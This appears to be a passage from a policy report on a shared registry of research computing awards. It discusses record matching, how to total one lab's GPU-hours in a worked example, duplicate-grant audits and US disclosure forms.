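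NAIRR's questions are less direct. Its 2024 instructions asked which systems the team had recently used and at what scale, but this question came under "team preparedness" and served to show experience. A lab could answer it fully without mentioning an allocation it had won but not yet started to use. Michael and Middelkoop's 2025 guidance asks for the project's "specific need" for NAIRR resources and for related grant funding. Neither version requires a list of current allocations with amounts.

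NAIRR's reviewers check the size of each request closely. Michael and Middelkoop warn that a reviewer is "effectively grading a math problem" and must be able to follow every step from the planned experiments to the hours requested. NAIRR can therefore know in some detail how much computing a project needs but little about how much the lab already has. A short table in the application, with one row for each current award, would provide some of that missing information without a new database. Programs could then check a sample of the answers against the public lists.

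### The records side by side

In the table, "public" means anyone can see the information, and "held" means the organization has it but does not generally publish it. Website listings count as public even if there is no file to download.

| Record | Who holds it | PI and institution | Amount, machine and dates | Usage | Download |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR awards | NAIRR Pilot allocations team | Public | Machine public; amount and dates held | Held | Web list |
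| ACCESS awards | ACCESS | Public | Public | See XDMoD | Searchable web list |
| ACCESS XDMoD | Buffalo metrics team | Held; some users can search by PI | Held; summaries public | Held; summaries public | Chart export and Python tool |
| XDMoD for non-ACCESS machines | Buffalo metrics team | User's name and organization held; PI optional | Machine and job dates held; award amount not required | Held | NSF staff only |
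| INCITE awards | ALCF and OLCF | Public | Public | Held | Fact sheets |
| ALCC awards | Department of Energy | Public | Public | Held by the computing centers | Yearly list |
| EuroHPC awards | EuroHPC JU | Public | Public | Held by the hosting centers | Web list |
| CloudBank accounts | CloudBank | Held | Held | Held; Buffalo team also collects data | No public file |
| Direct credits from AWS or Google | The company | Held | Held | Held; customer sees own account | Customer's own data only |

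## Matching records to one group and adding up its compute

To work out how much computing a lab holds from a full set of award records, someone still has to decide who belongs to the lab, find the awards under each member's name, and convert hours, credits and dollars into one unit. Those choices can change the total severalfold, even when every record is correct.

### Deciding who belongs to a group

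A registry could add up compute by person, PI, lab, institution, or company together with its owners. The table applies each rule to four ordinary situations.

| Count by | Postdoc wins her own award | Five co-PIs lead one project | Professor starts a company | Student moves to another lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Postdoc only | Divided among everyone who used the time | Whoever uses the company's award | Total follows the student |
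| PI | Postdoc, not the professor | All under the lead PI | The company's PI, who may be someone else | Student's own awards stay under her name |
| Lab | Professor's lab | Divided among five labs | Separate, unless staff overlap | Old lab before the move, new lab after |
| Institution | The university | Divided among their employers | Outside the university | Changes only if the new lab is elsewhere |
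| Company and owners | No effect | No effect | Joined to the professor if she owns enough of it | No effect |

Counting by PI is easiest because most award records name one, but it can split a lab's compute among several people. ACCESS allows a postdoc to lead a project of any size and a graduate student to lead one of the two smallest sizes under an advisor's guidance, so a single lab can hold awards under several PIs. ACCESS also asks close collaborators to file one joint request, with one as PI and the rest as co-PIs. A count by PI would credit the whole project to the PI and none of it to the co-PIs.

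Counting by person breaks labs up further, dividing their computing into smaller pieces as students run more of the jobs. White and colleagues found that the number of active users per PI on ACCESS and its predecessor rose steadily from 2014 to 2023, mainly because of graduate students, while the number of PIs stayed flat. Counting by institution avoids this problem but combines hundreds of unrelated labs at a large university, so it suits national statistics better than a decision about one project.

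Companies need a separate rule. The NAIRR Pilot accepted startups with federal grants in 2024, so a professor's spin-out could hold one award while her lab held another. Under Egan and Heim's one-quarter ownership test, the spin-out's compute would count with the professor's if she owned 30 percent of the company but not if she owned 20 percent, even though she might direct the research in both cases.

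Canada already has a system that handles most of these situations. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions about the CCDB* describes a national account database that gives each person one lasting identifier and a separate identifier for each role. A role combines a position, an institution and a sponsor, usually the professor the person works for. A student who changes labs keeps her personal identifier and applies for a new role. Because every job on the national clusters carries a role identifier, her earlier jobs still count toward the old lab and her later ones toward the new lab.

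The Canadian database is less helpful for shared projects. When a PI wins time on a cluster in the yearly competition, the database automatically gives access to the co-PIs and to everyone the PI and co-PIs sponsor. If a PI and four co-PIs each sponsor eight people, 45 people could use the allocation. The list shows who may run jobs, which is a much larger group than any one lab.

A workable definition of a lab is one faculty member plus everyone who works under her, with a start and end date for each person. A registry would divide shared projects among labs, and one used for safety vetting would also include any company the faculty member controls. The worked example below uses this definition.

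### Matching records to people

Record matching usually goes from the most reliable evidence to the least:

1. **Exact match.** If two records contain the same persistent identifier, the software links them.
2. **Probabilistic match.** For the remaining records, the software compares names, institutions and email addresses and estimates the chance that two records belong to one person.
3. **Human review.** A person checks the pairs that the software cannot settle.

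The second step is often needed. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, matched authors first by their ID in OpenAlex, a database of scientific papers, then by ORCID iD, and finally by surname and first initial. Only about 56 percent of the author-paper pairs had an ORCID iD.

Suppose a registry lists 20,000 researchers, and a new award record for one of them has no identifier. Before any fields are compared, the odds that a particular entry is the right one are about 1 to 20,000. In probabilistic matching, each field that agrees multiplies those odds by *m/u*, where *m* is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person, and *u* is the probability that it agrees when they belong to different people.

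If the surname and initial agree, with *m* = 0.95 and *u* = 0.001, the odds of a match rise 950-fold. If the institution agrees too, with *m* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.005, they rise another 180-fold, to about 8.6 to 1, or a 90 percent chance. For a surname so common that *u* is 0.02, the same evidence gives only a 30 percent chance. A registry might link pairs above 99 percent automatically, drop those below 5 percent, and send the rest, including both of these, to a reviewer.

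The calculation assumes that each field supplies independent evidence, but email addresses often don't. ACCESS requires the addresses of PIs and users to match their institutions and no longer accepts personal Gmail accounts (*Important update*, 2025). The email domain therefore repeats the institution and should not raise the odds again. A match on the whole address is strong evidence, but only until the researcher changes jobs and gets a new address.

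A reviewer can read material that the software cannot easily compare. For example, INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* requires each investigator to list past positions and all collaborators from the previous five years. Asking the PI is often the quickest check, and the PI may also have a legal right to correct a mistake. Reviewers could start with the largest users, since White and colleagues found that a tenth of PIs accounted for almost 80 percent of ACCESS's batch computing. This could still miss a large user whose records the software had failed to connect.

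### False matches, missed matches and their rates

A *false match* joins the records of two different people, while a *missed match* leaves one person's records separate. *What It Costs to Trust a Source* (2026), which examines databases of research papers, calls these errors "lumping" and "splitting". *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) gives a likely example of lumping, in which OpenAlex credited a single Xiaohong Chen with 19,030 publications under varied names and institutions.

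A false match in a compute registry would add another group's hours to a lab's total and might lead a program to deny the lab its next award, while a missed match would make the lab's total too low. A program that uses totals to allocate scarce computing time should therefore require strong evidence before linking two records. A safety reviewer can tolerate more false matches, as long as someone checks each match before acting on it.

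Published error rates vary widely. Lerchenmueller and Sorenson (2016), in *Author Disambiguation in PubMed*, tested a system that groups biomedical papers by author. They checked its matches against the IDs that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) assigns to principal investigators, using data on 36,987 scientists and 355,921 articles. Of the system's matches, 99.51 percent were right (its *precision*), and it found 99.64 percent of the true matches (its *recall*). Both rates were similar for common and uncommon surnames.

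Other tests are less encouraging. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (2025) found that OpenAlex's precision was "not high" and that it had trouble with scholars who have identical names. *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications* (2026) matched funding organizations rather than people. In a hand check of papers from Web of Science, about 96 percent of the funders it identified were right, but it found only 73 to 78 percent of the funders the papers acknowledged. For OpenAlex, the share found was 64 to 68 percent.

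The more awards a lab has, the more likely it is that at least one match will be missed. Connecting four records takes three correct links. If each link has a 75 percent chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of finding all three is 42 percent. At the recall that Lerchenmueller and Sorenson measured, the chance of finding all three is 99 percent.

Recall, the share of true links found, would give a registry's users a much better idea of how many awards are missing from the totals than a splitting rate would. *Author Name Disambiguation for PubMed* defines its splitting rate as the number of record pairs wrongly left apart divided by all pairs left apart. A registry of 10,000 records has about 50 million possible pairs, nearly all of them of different people, so a splitting rate of only 0.001 percent would still mean about 500 missed links.

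None of these tests used compute awards. A scientific paper offers clues, such as coauthors and references, that a public award list often lacks. But programs can require an identifier on the application form. *Building a PubMed knowledge graph* credits NIH's PI IDs with "extremely high fidelity" because applicants use the same ID for every grant application. Canada's Alliance gets a similar result by refusing requests for a second personal identifier. Each system covers only one funder or country, so a shared registry would need an identifier that several programs recognize.

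### What the identifiers prove

Researchers register for their own ORCID iDs and keep them when they change jobs. They verify their iDs by signing in to ORCID, which prevents an applicant from mistyping a digit or entering someone else's iD. The sign-in proves that the applicant controls the account, but it doesn't confirm her legal name or rule out a second iD. A program can post an award to her ORCID profile with her permission, but the entry has no field for an amount of compute. *What It Costs to Trust a Source* also warns against assuming that any ORCID record is complete.

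Even an exact match on an ORCID iD can be wrong if a database attached the iD to the wrong person. *Beyond coauthorship* found that OpenAlex occasionally made this mistake, and a check of frequently published names found 164 possible cases of one researcher split into two. A registry should therefore collect each iD from the researcher's sign-in rather than copy it from another database.

A Research Organization Registry (ROR) ID identifies an institution, so software can match "UIUC" and "University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign" to the same university. The ID doesn't prove that an applicant works at the university or distinguish between labs within it. It also doesn't show who owns a company, and a new spin-out may not have a ROR ID.

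A university login is better evidence of where someone works, though some universities check identity more carefully than others. The *eID assurance model suitability assessment* from AARC, a European project on research logins, describes how hard it has been to get consistent identity assurance from home institutions. It considers having users also confirm their identity with a national electronic ID.

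EuroHPC now has a check of this kind. Users of its Federation Platform sign in through MyAccessID, a service of the European research network organization GÉANT. Each user has one persistent identifier across all connected services, according to GÉANT's *MyAccessID*, and can link several logins to one account. Öster (2025), in *The EuroHPC Federation Platform (and link with EOSC AAI)*, lists two ways to establish a strong identity: biometric passport validation and national electronic IDs. The platform also supports people without an institutional login, such as industry users (Lanzanova, 2026).

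GÉANT still describes identity verification as a pilot, but IT4Innovations' *EFP Account* already says users of the Czech center must verify their identity with a passport. The center then links the new account to any older one with a matching email address. Every member of a project registers through the platform, so the American professor would have a MyAccessID identifier if she ran jobs on her Finnish colleague's award. A registry that used EuroHPC's member lists could find her, even though the award is in her colleague's name.

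A passport check establishes who a user is but not which lab she works for, so a registry would also need her affiliation. The billing records that Heim and colleagues would use to measure a customer's computing identify the payer, who may be the student, the professor or a central university office. One university account may cover dozens of labs, and one lab may have several accounts.

### A worked example for one lab

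The imaginary lab's awards for one calendar year show how to add up a group's compute. The amounts below are invented but fall within the ranges the programs publish. This version adds an ACCESS project led by the lab's postdoc, and five researchers share the INCITE award.

The sums need a common unit, and the example uses one hour on an Nvidia H100, a GPU widely used for AI. Older GPUs do less work in an hour. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Allocations and compute scheduling* ranks GPUs by their speed at two levels of numerical precision and by their memory. Each score is relative to an older Nvidia chip, the A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory:

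*units = 1.6 × standard-precision speed + 1.6 × low-precision speed + 0.8 × memory*

The A100 scores 4.0. The H100 scores 1.6 × 3.44 + 1.6 × 3.17 + 0.8 × 2.0, or about 12.2, so one H100-hour is worth roughly three A100-hours. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, uses these units to compare its allocations on four national clusters and add them up, as a shared registry would have to do on a larger scale. The total is 4,000 units, which Mila counts as 328 H100s.

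Other centers value the H100 differently. Illinois Computes, a University of Illinois program, treats one H100-hour as about two A100-hours. REANNZ, New Zealand's research network, charges 4.5 times as much for an H100-hour as for an A100-hour, according to its *What Is an Allocation?*. Prices can reflect demand as well as speed, so none of these ratios is simply correct. The example uses Canada's ratio of three because the formula behind it is public.

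The other assumptions are:

- **ACCESS credits:** 133.3 credits buy one H100-hour on DeltaAI, a machine at the University of Illinois. Illinois Computes sends requests below 11,250 H100-hours to ACCESS's two smallest project types, and ACCESS's *Use credits* gives 1.5 million credits as the limit for the larger of them. Dividing the credits by the hours gives the rate.
- **Nodes and cloud prices:** as in the earlier comparison with a 10²⁶-operation run, an Aurora node counts as six H100s, a EuroHPC node counts as four, and an H100-hour in the cloud costs $4. The lab spends its cloud credits only on GPUs.
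- **Shared awards:** the five INCITE researchers plan to use equal shares, and the Finnish colleague has promised the American lab a quarter of the EuroHPC award.

The last three columns of the table are in H100-hours.

| Award and PI | Amount | Whole award | Lab's share | Lab's usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, Delta supercomputer (professor) | 30,000 A100-hours | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| NAIRR, Azure credits (professor) | $20,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 3,750 |
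| ACCESS, DeltaAI (postdoc) | 750,000 credits | 5,625 | 5,625 | 2,250 |
| INCITE, Aurora (professor) | 500,000 node-hours | 3,000,000 | 600,000 | 360,000 |
| EuroHPC (Finnish colleague) | 40,000 node-hours | 160,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| AWS credits (student) | $5,000 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| **Total** | | **3,181,875** | **661,875** | **425,250** |

The lab used 64 percent of the compute available to it. It used much less than its share on Aurora, where its partners ran more of the jobs, and more than its share of the EuroHPC award.

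Suppose we want a total for the university, and one of the other four INCITE researchers works in a different lab there and used 720,000 H100-hours of the project's time. The university's remaining labs used 300,000 of the 400,000 H100-hours they hold in unrelated awards. The whole INCITE team used 2.7 million H100-hours.

| Count by | What it includes | Allocated | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI | The professor's three awards in full | 3,015,000 | 2,711,750 |
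| Lab | The lab's share of all six awards | 661,875 | 425,250 |
| Institution | The lab, the other INCITE researcher's share and the remaining labs | 1,661,875 | 1,445,250 |

The professor's total is larger than her whole university's because counting by PI includes all of the INCITE award, while counting by institution includes only two of the five shares. Both totals are correct under their own rules, but a registry that published either one without its rule would mislead people.

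The lab's total depends heavily on how the INCITE team divides its time. If the professor's share were 40 percent instead of 20, the total would nearly double. If an Aurora GPU did half the work of an H100, the total would drop to 361,875. Using Illinois's A100 ratio of 2 or New Zealand's 4.5 would change the total by less than 1 percent.

Usage figures from different programs may not be comparable either. Canada's Alliance counts a job's usage as everything it prevents others from using. In one of its examples, a job that requests one GPU unit and five processor cores, on a machine with three cores per unit, counts as 1.66 units, more than a plain log of GPU-hours would record. The Alliance also treats an allocation as a target for average use, so a group can exceed it when demand is low.

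### The main ways to get the total wrong

An award can be counted twice if both the granting program and the resource provider report it. If NAIRR and Microsoft both reported the professor's $20,000 in Azure credits, her lab's total would be overstated by 5,000 H100-hours. If INCITE and Argonne both reported the Aurora award, the lab would gain another 600,000, which would almost double its total. The solution is for the granting program to number each award and for the resource provider to report usage under that number. EuroHPC's platform could make this easier in Europe. Lanzanova says staff used to transfer accepted projects to each supercomputer by hand, but the platform now does this automatically.

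**Mixing periods.** The example assumes that every award fits within the calendar year. If the six-month EuroHPC award began on October 1, only half of it would fall in the year, and the lab's share would drop from 40,000 H100-hours to 20,000. ACCESS projects can last as long as the research grant that supports them. The postdoc's 5,625 hours, spread over a three-year grant, come to 1,875 a year. Dividing an award evenly over time is a reasonable default, but a lab can use most of its hours in one month, so a registry should keep the original dates.

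A registry overcounts a shared project when each researcher reports the whole award. If all five INCITE researchers did this, the registry would show 15 million H100-hours instead of 3 million. Recording the project once, with shares that add up to 100 percent, prevents this. INCITE already requires a management plan explaining how a team with several groups will divide its time, so the program can get the planned shares from there. But plans change, and a safety reviewer may also want to know the most that one lab could use. For the professor's lab, that is the full 3 million, which should not be added to her partners' totals.

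**An old price can give the wrong number of GPU-hours.** The lab's $25,000 in cloud credits buys 6,250 H100-hours at $4 each, but would buy 10,000 at $2.50. ACCESS credits can change in value too. Boerner, Deems and colleagues (2023), in *ACCESS*, call the credits "a universal currency" but describe a pilot that would let resource providers change their exchange rates with supply and demand. White and colleagues avoid this problem in their comparisons by using each machine's fixed base rate. A registry could store the original dollars or credits with the date, then replace its estimate once the usage log shows the actual GPU-hours.

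### When the records leave someone out

Matching can connect only the people and organizations that the records name. If a project doesn't disclose a collaborator, or if an organization exists mainly to hold awards for someone else, the group's compute total may be too low even when every identifier is valid. A passport check confirms who opened an account, but another person may be directing the work.

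Programs prohibit some of this. ACCESS does not allow a PI to act merely as a proxy for a foreign researcher, and it makes the PI responsible for checking that every user on the project is eligible. These rules depend largely on what the PI discloses. INCITE doesn't require applicants to document their current and pending support, so reviewers may find little in its proposals to compare with a registry's entries.

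## What research funding databases show about pooling records

Agencies that fund research face much the same problem as programs that allocate computing time. A scientist can win grants from several agencies, and each agency keeps its own records. Some agencies publish their awards, a few share confidential records with one another, and the US government requires researchers to list their other support. Auditors and outside researchers have searched these records for work that two grants paid for. They confirmed very little duplication, but the audits used small samples, and none of the searches tested whether pooled records give the right total for a single group.

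### Public databases of grants

NIH RePORTER lets anyone look up a scientist's grants and the publications and patents linked to them. It covers NIH and several other US health agencies, according to NIH's *Check Out These Public Federal Funding Databases to Learn More About Funding* (2025). The UK's Gateway to Research offers a similar search of British public grants. The EU's CORDIS lists the organizations in each project and the EU's contribution. USAspending covers far more money than any of these, from defense contracts to research grants. However, it identifies the university that received a grant but not the professor who leads the work, so it is little help in adding up one lab's funding.

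Adding up records can give the wrong total even in a good database. In a 2013 guide to RePORTER, NIH explained that it updates most records weekly but freezes the costs of a large grant's subprojects at the end of each fiscal year. If the parent grant later changes, the subproject costs no longer add up to the grant's total. A compute registry would have the same problem if it recorded each lab's share of an INCITE award only once and the program then enlarged the award. An NIH chart also shows that other agencies' data in RePORTER start and stop at different dates, so coverage varies by year.

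World RePORT combines the records of large biomedical funders in several countries. In the United States, Federal RePORTER let users search across agencies by project leader or abstract text, which made it the nearest public equivalent to a shared registry for grants. The site has since closed, so researchers who want to compare agencies' awards have to collect many of them separately.

Funders need to change little to pool their records, as one temporary collection shows. *A living mapping review for COVID-19 funded research projects* collected data from some funders in a standard spreadsheet and searched other funders' public databases for words such as "coronavirus". It screened new entries every week and regularly checked for duplicates to remove. A compute registry could begin the same way, with a spreadsheet from each program, long before anyone connected the programs' software.

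### The search for duplicate grants

The largest search, published in *Nature* in 2013 by Harold Garner of Virginia Tech and colleagues, used only public summaries of awards from NIH, NSF, the Departments of Energy and Defense, and the breast cancer charity Susan G. Komen. Virginia Tech's *Double-dipping scientists may have received millions in duplicate funding* (2013) gives the number of summaries as 858,717, while HealthDay's *More Oversight Urged for Money Spent on Research* (2013) gives it as more than 630,000.

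The team used software that scores how similar two texts are, then read the 1,300 most similar pairs by hand. The Transmitter's *Money matters* reports that the team left out shared equipment and large projects involving several agencies. The team found significant overlap in 167 pairs. Those grants totaled about $200 million, and the team estimated that $69 million of this might have paid for the same work twice. It found 39 pairs worth more than $20 million for 2007 to 2011 alone.

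The $69 million is about 35 cents of every $1,000 of the roughly $200 billion of funding in the database. Garner also suggested that duplication could reach 2.5 percent of funding, or $5.1 billion since 1985, which is 74 times the total for the pairs. That estimate depends on the software missing duplicate grants as often as it misses plagiarized papers, which can't be confirmed from the public summaries. Garner had also founded a company that sells a commercial version of the software. Only the lower figure has evidence behind it, and the pairs it counts were suspected rather than confirmed duplicates.

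Some of them had innocent explanations. Scientists often ask different agencies to pay for different parts of a project, and an agency may already have noticed an overlap and cut the budget. Chemistry World's *Duplicate grants could be costing US science agencies millions* reported the agencies' replies. NIH said that two grants on one topic may use different methods, and that its staff look for overlap at several stages. NSF said that it requires applicants to report other funding for a proposal and withdraws its grant if another sponsor is already paying.

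Garner's team needed the full grant files to settle the question and did not have them. Short summaries are a weak substitute. Garner had coauthored an earlier study of 72,011 biomedical papers, *Systematic Characterizations of Text Similarity in Full Text Biomedical Publications* (Sun, Errami and colleagues, 2010), which found that similar abstracts caught almost every pair with similar full texts. But the specificity was only 20.1 percent, so many pairs with similar abstracts did not have similar full texts. *One Project, Two Grants?*, by Cossins, reports that *Nature*'s reporters later obtained the files on 22 of the suspicious grant pairs through freedom-of-information requests. Nobody could use such a request to obtain a cloud company's own files.

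Some duplicate funding is deliberate. Richards reports in *Double Grants, Double Trouble* that Craig Grimes, an electrical engineer at Pennsylvania State University, pleaded guilty to taking money from both NSF and the Department of Energy for one study of turning carbon dioxide into fuel with sunlight. Neither agency could have found the other's grant by searching only its own awards. Garner's team proposed a central database of all grant proposals, which would let agencies catch such cases before paying.

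### What the auditors found

Three government audits looked for duplicates in agencies' own files or compared one agency's projects with another's. In 2013, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, audited two research agencies at the Department of Agriculture. The HHS Office of Inspector General published *The National Institutes of Health Has Controls to Mitigate the Risk* in 2020, and GAO's *Biomedical Research* (2022) examined medical research funded by the Department of Defense (DOD).

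| Audit | Projects checked | Compared with | Duplicates or overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2013 | 20, chosen at random | Projects at the two agriculture agencies | None |
| HHS Office of Inspector General, 2020 | 116 of 51,168 NIH grants | Other NIH grants | None |
| GAO, 2022 | 25 DOD projects | NIH and Veterans Affairs projects | One pair, which staff had already fixed |

The inspector general concluded that NIH's controls were effective, but the sample is weak evidence about NIH as a whole. Of the 116 grants, 71 belonged to the three investigators with the most awards, one of whom held 42 conference grants. The auditors picked only the other 45 at random. Even if 5 percent of NIH's grants duplicated another, a random sample of 45 would include none of them about one time in ten. The audit also left out grants to small businesses, although the same office had warned in 2014 that the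 health department relied on those companies' own statements about funding from other agencies. In 2019 the inspector general found that the department had not yet acted on the office's recommendation to improve the checks.

To avoid funding the same work twice, NIH checks the about 80,000 applications it receives each year for repeated investigators, titles and organization numbers. Before making an award, staff read the applicant's list of other support. After the award, they use text-matching software to find similar grants, and experts read the closest matches. If two grants turn out to pay for the same work, NIH ends one and takes the money back.

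Other agencies did less. GAO's *Grants Management* (2017) found that only two of the six agencies it examined had formal instructions for catching duplicate grants, and that government-wide grant guidance included no instruction to check for them. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention expected grant managers to know what other funding their grantees had. One Department of Agriculture program was more careful. Its staff searched the department's research database, recorded the date and keywords of each search, and then phoned the winner to ask whether any other grant covered the work.

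In the 2013 audit, GAO found that one agency's records were typically at least six months old when they reached that database. About a third of the other agency's competitive grants didn't go through the database check. A shared registry could fail in the same ways if records are uploaded late or nobody requires reviewers to search it.

### A database that agencies share before making awards

The closest working model for a confidential registry is Query View Report, which gives DOD staff access to all NIH and Veterans Affairs grants since 1970, with data on the researchers. The agencies also developed it to share information on applications. In 2012 GAO found that the databases DOD, NIH and Veterans Affairs used did not always give staff the information they needed to choose grants. DOD's medical research program and NIH began connecting their systems that year, and DOD staff first used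 the resulting system to review applications in fiscal year 2019.

If DOD wants to fund a project that another agency is also considering, staff from both agencies can divide the tasks or agree that one agency will pay for everything. In the pair that GAO identified, DOD had the researcher's university remove a major task from the proposal, and it cut the budget to match.

DOD officials told GAO that Query View Report had helped them find overlap and save money. GAO doesn't say whether the system uncovered that pair, and it didn't compare the number of duplicates before and after the agencies connected their records. The one overlap in 25 projects is good evidence that staff can resolve a conflict they know about, but weak evidence of how many conflicts the shared database helps them find.

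Two practical details matter for a compute registry. Connecting three agencies took about seven years, even though all three belonged to one government, funded medical research and counted in dollars. Exporting records was so slow that GAO downloaded the abstracts from Federal RePORTER instead of asking NIH staff to extract them by hand. New agencies can also start outside such arrangements. In 2024 GAO found that the draft charter of a committee set up to coordinate ARPA-H, a recently created health research agency, included nothing on how members would help avoid duplicate funding.

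### How the US disclosure form works

Most federal agencies learn about a scientist's other support mainly by asking the scientist. NIH's *Current and Pending (Other) Support Common Form* (version approved through October 2026) lists what each senior person on a project must report. NIH has required the common form since January 25, 2026, according to UConn, and withdraws applications that use the wrong form. NSF uses a common form too.

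The first part lists all the scientist's active projects and proposals under review, including the new proposal. Each entry gives the source of support, the dates, the total amount in dollars, a short description and how many months a year the scientist will spend on the project. The scientist must also describe any overlap with the new proposal, or enter "none".

The second part is for *in-kind contributions*, meaning non-cash help from outside the institution. The form's examples include equipment, laboratory space, data, services and students. A scientist must list a contribution only if it is worth $5,000 or more and requires some of her time. She certifies that the whole form is current, accurate and complete, and leaving something out can lead to prosecution. NIH asks for the form only when an application is likely to win funding, while the other agencies covered by Caltech's *Disclosure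 Chart* ask for it with the proposal.

Agencies use the form to look for three kinds of overlap. *Scientific overlap* means two projects propose the same research. *Budgetary overlap* means two sponsors would pay for the same item, such as a microscope or a salary. *Commitment overlap* means a scientist has promised more than 12 months of work in a year. If the imaginary professor promised five months to one project and four to each of two others, the total would be 13 months, though each promise would look reasonable alone.

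Commitment overlap is the closest thing in grant funding to combined compute, because reviewers have to add up a researcher's committed time across every sponsor. All the sponsors measure that time in months, so reviewers can compare the total with the 12 months in a year. Compute has no such limit, so a program would have to set its own.

### Whether supercomputer time and cloud credits belong on the form

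NIH's instructions, Caltech's June 2026 chart of the main federal agencies' rules, and Stanford's *NSF Current and Pending Support Resources* do not mention supercomputer time or cloud credits. Scientists have to use the general rules to decide whether to disclose these resources, and those rules support different answers.

The definition of support includes both, since it covers "all resources made available" to a scientist for research, from any source and whether or not they have a monetary value. But the reporting rules depend on which part of the form applies. An INCITE award supports a project that won a competition, so the professor could reasonably list it among her active projects, where no $5,000 minimum applies. If she treats the same hours as an in-kind contribution, she needs to report them only if they require a commitment of her time. Her students will spend weeks running jobs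 on Aurora, but the program may not require a set number of months from her.

An award might also be missing for other reasons. Stanford tells its researchers to leave out gifts, which by its definition include "equipment time". A contribution isn't a gift if the donor expects something in return, such as access to the results, so free cloud credits may or may not count as gifts, depending on their terms. Researchers also don't have to list core facilities and shared equipment that are broadly available. Stanford applies this exemption to its own facilities, which would plainly cover a campus cluster. Caltech's wording doesn't specify whose facilities are exempt, so someone might argue that it covers a national supercomputer. That reading seems weak for Aurora, because labs have to compete for time on it with proposals.

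At $4 per H100-hour, the imaginary lab's share of its six awards is worth about $2.65 million, all of which could go unreported. Each award meets the $5,000 threshold.

| Award | Estimated value of the lab's share | Main reason it might not appear on the professor's form |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, Delta | $40,000 | No set commitment of her time |
| NAIRR, Azure credits | $20,000 | No set commitment of her time |
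| ACCESS, DeltaAI | $22,500 | In the postdoc's name |
| INCITE, Aurora | $2.4 million | She treats Aurora as a shared facility |
| EuroHPC | $160,000 | In the Finnish colleague's name |
| AWS credits | $5,000 | In the student's name; possibly a gift |

A careful professor might list all six, because the definition includes resources she gets through other people. But the postdoc and student may not have to file their own forms, because the form is for senior and key people, and NIH notes that this typically excludes graduate students.

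Even a complete answer may be split between two documents. NSF requires scientists to list in-kind contributions to the proposed project in the proposal's facilities section, and contributions to their other work on the disclosure form. If the professor asked NSF for money to continue the molecule project, her Aurora hours would go in the facilities section, but if she proposed a project on another subject, they would go on the form. An official who collected only the forms would miss the computing most relevant to each proposal.

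A form that lists no computing time might mean that the lab has none, or that the professor didn't think the rules required listing it. Agencies could remove most of this doubt by stating whether awarded computing time must be reported and adding a field for the machine and the number of hours. Without those changes, a registry can't treat the forms as a record of the computing time researchers hold.

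### Checking what researchers leave out

In *Important Notice No. 149* (2025), NSF "reserves the right" from December 2, 2025 to run analytical tools on proposals and awards to find support that researchers failed to disclose. The notice doesn't name the databases the tools will search or give any results. Universities must also keep copies of the contracts, grants and other agreements behind the support researchers disclose, so NSF can ask for proof.

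These tools would work much better on grants than on compute. Software could compare a scientist's form with RePORTER and find an NIH grant she had omitted. It could check the form against INCITE's public list in the same way, but it could not find a student's AWS credits. Even with a record of the credits, NSF would have a hard time proving that the professor should have listed them, because the rules don't say whether she had to.

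Under a stricter rule in the same notice, each university that receives NSF money directly must report yearly on support worth $50,000 or more from a source associated with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Gifts do count under this rule, and NSF's definition of a gift again includes "equipment time". Free hours on a Chinese company's computers would fit that wording, though NSF doesn't give them as an example.

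NSF applies the $50,000 threshold to the total each source gives in the reporting year, so two $30,000 gifts from one company would count, but one $30,000 gift from each of two companies would not. A compute registry would help in the second case.

### How far the comparison with compute goes

Grant databases are a fairly good model for how a registry could detect duplicate research. Software can pick out similar project summaries, and staff with the full proposals can decide whether the work is the same. That process would work for allocations too, because applicants for computing time also describe their projects in words. The lesson from DOD and NIH is to share applications as well as awards, and to give decision makers direct access.

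The comparison is much weaker for totals. The disclosure form can require scientists to convert foreign currency into dollars because exchange rates exist. Nobody sets an official rate for converting GPU-hours between different machines, and computing centers disagree about what an H100-hour is worth. None of the duplicate-funding studies tests whether a database assigned each grant to the right lab. An auditor can find two similar grants without deciding where a lab begins and ends.

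Late records are also a bigger problem for compute than for grants. A record that arrives six months late may still be useful for a grant that runs for several years. EuroHPC's AI awards for scientists last only six months, so the same record would arrive after the computing time had expired. NIH can end a duplicate grant and recover the money, but a computing program can cancel only the hours that a lab hasn't used, so it gains much more from checking before the award than from auditing afterward.

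The largest gap is in records from cloud companies. US law requires federal agencies to publish their grants, although courts can limit what public bodies disclose about individual recipients. A cloud company that gives credits directly to a student has no similar duty. Private funders sometimes publish anyway, as Susan G. Komen did with the grant summaries that Garner's team downloaded. But charities have reasons to show donors where their money goes, while a cloud company may not want to share a list of academic users who could become customers.

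## Where the shared records could sit, and who could query them

There are at least five ways to build a registry, and they differ in who has to give records to whom. A cloud company that refuses to publish a list of its academic customers might still answer a question about one of them, or join a calculation that keeps the list secret. In the table, a NAIRR reviewer wants to know what other compute the professor in the imaginary lab has.

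| Design | Where the records sit | What the reviewer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Public list | On an open website | Every published award in her name |
| Central confidential database | With one operator | Her awards, or only their total |
| Lookup service | With each program | Each program's current answer |
| Researcher-held records | In her own account | Whatever she agrees to share |
| Encrypted comparison | With each program | A match, a count or a total |

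### A public list

Programs that already publish their awards could start with a public list:

1. Each program posts the award with the PI's ORCID iD, the machine, the amount and the dates.
2. A script copies new entries into one table every week.
3. The operator links entries with the same identifier and converts the amounts to a common unit.
4. Anyone can search the table.

Nobody has to trust anyone else with confidential information, but users do have to trust the programs to post every award and to update the entry when an award grows or ends early. At five minutes per entry, one person could type in awards for NAIRR's roughly 900 teams and educators in about two weeks.

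A public list would work surprisingly well for the imaginary lab, because INCITE, EuroHPC and ACCESS publish the amounts of the awards that supply 97.5 percent of its compute. Someone would still have to know who belongs to the lab and what share of each award it gets. NAIRR's list would add two more awards, but not their amounts. Only the student's AWS credits would be missing altogether.

That result depends on one very large award on Aurora. A lab that ran everything on AWS and Google credits would not appear, and neither would any lab's actual usage.

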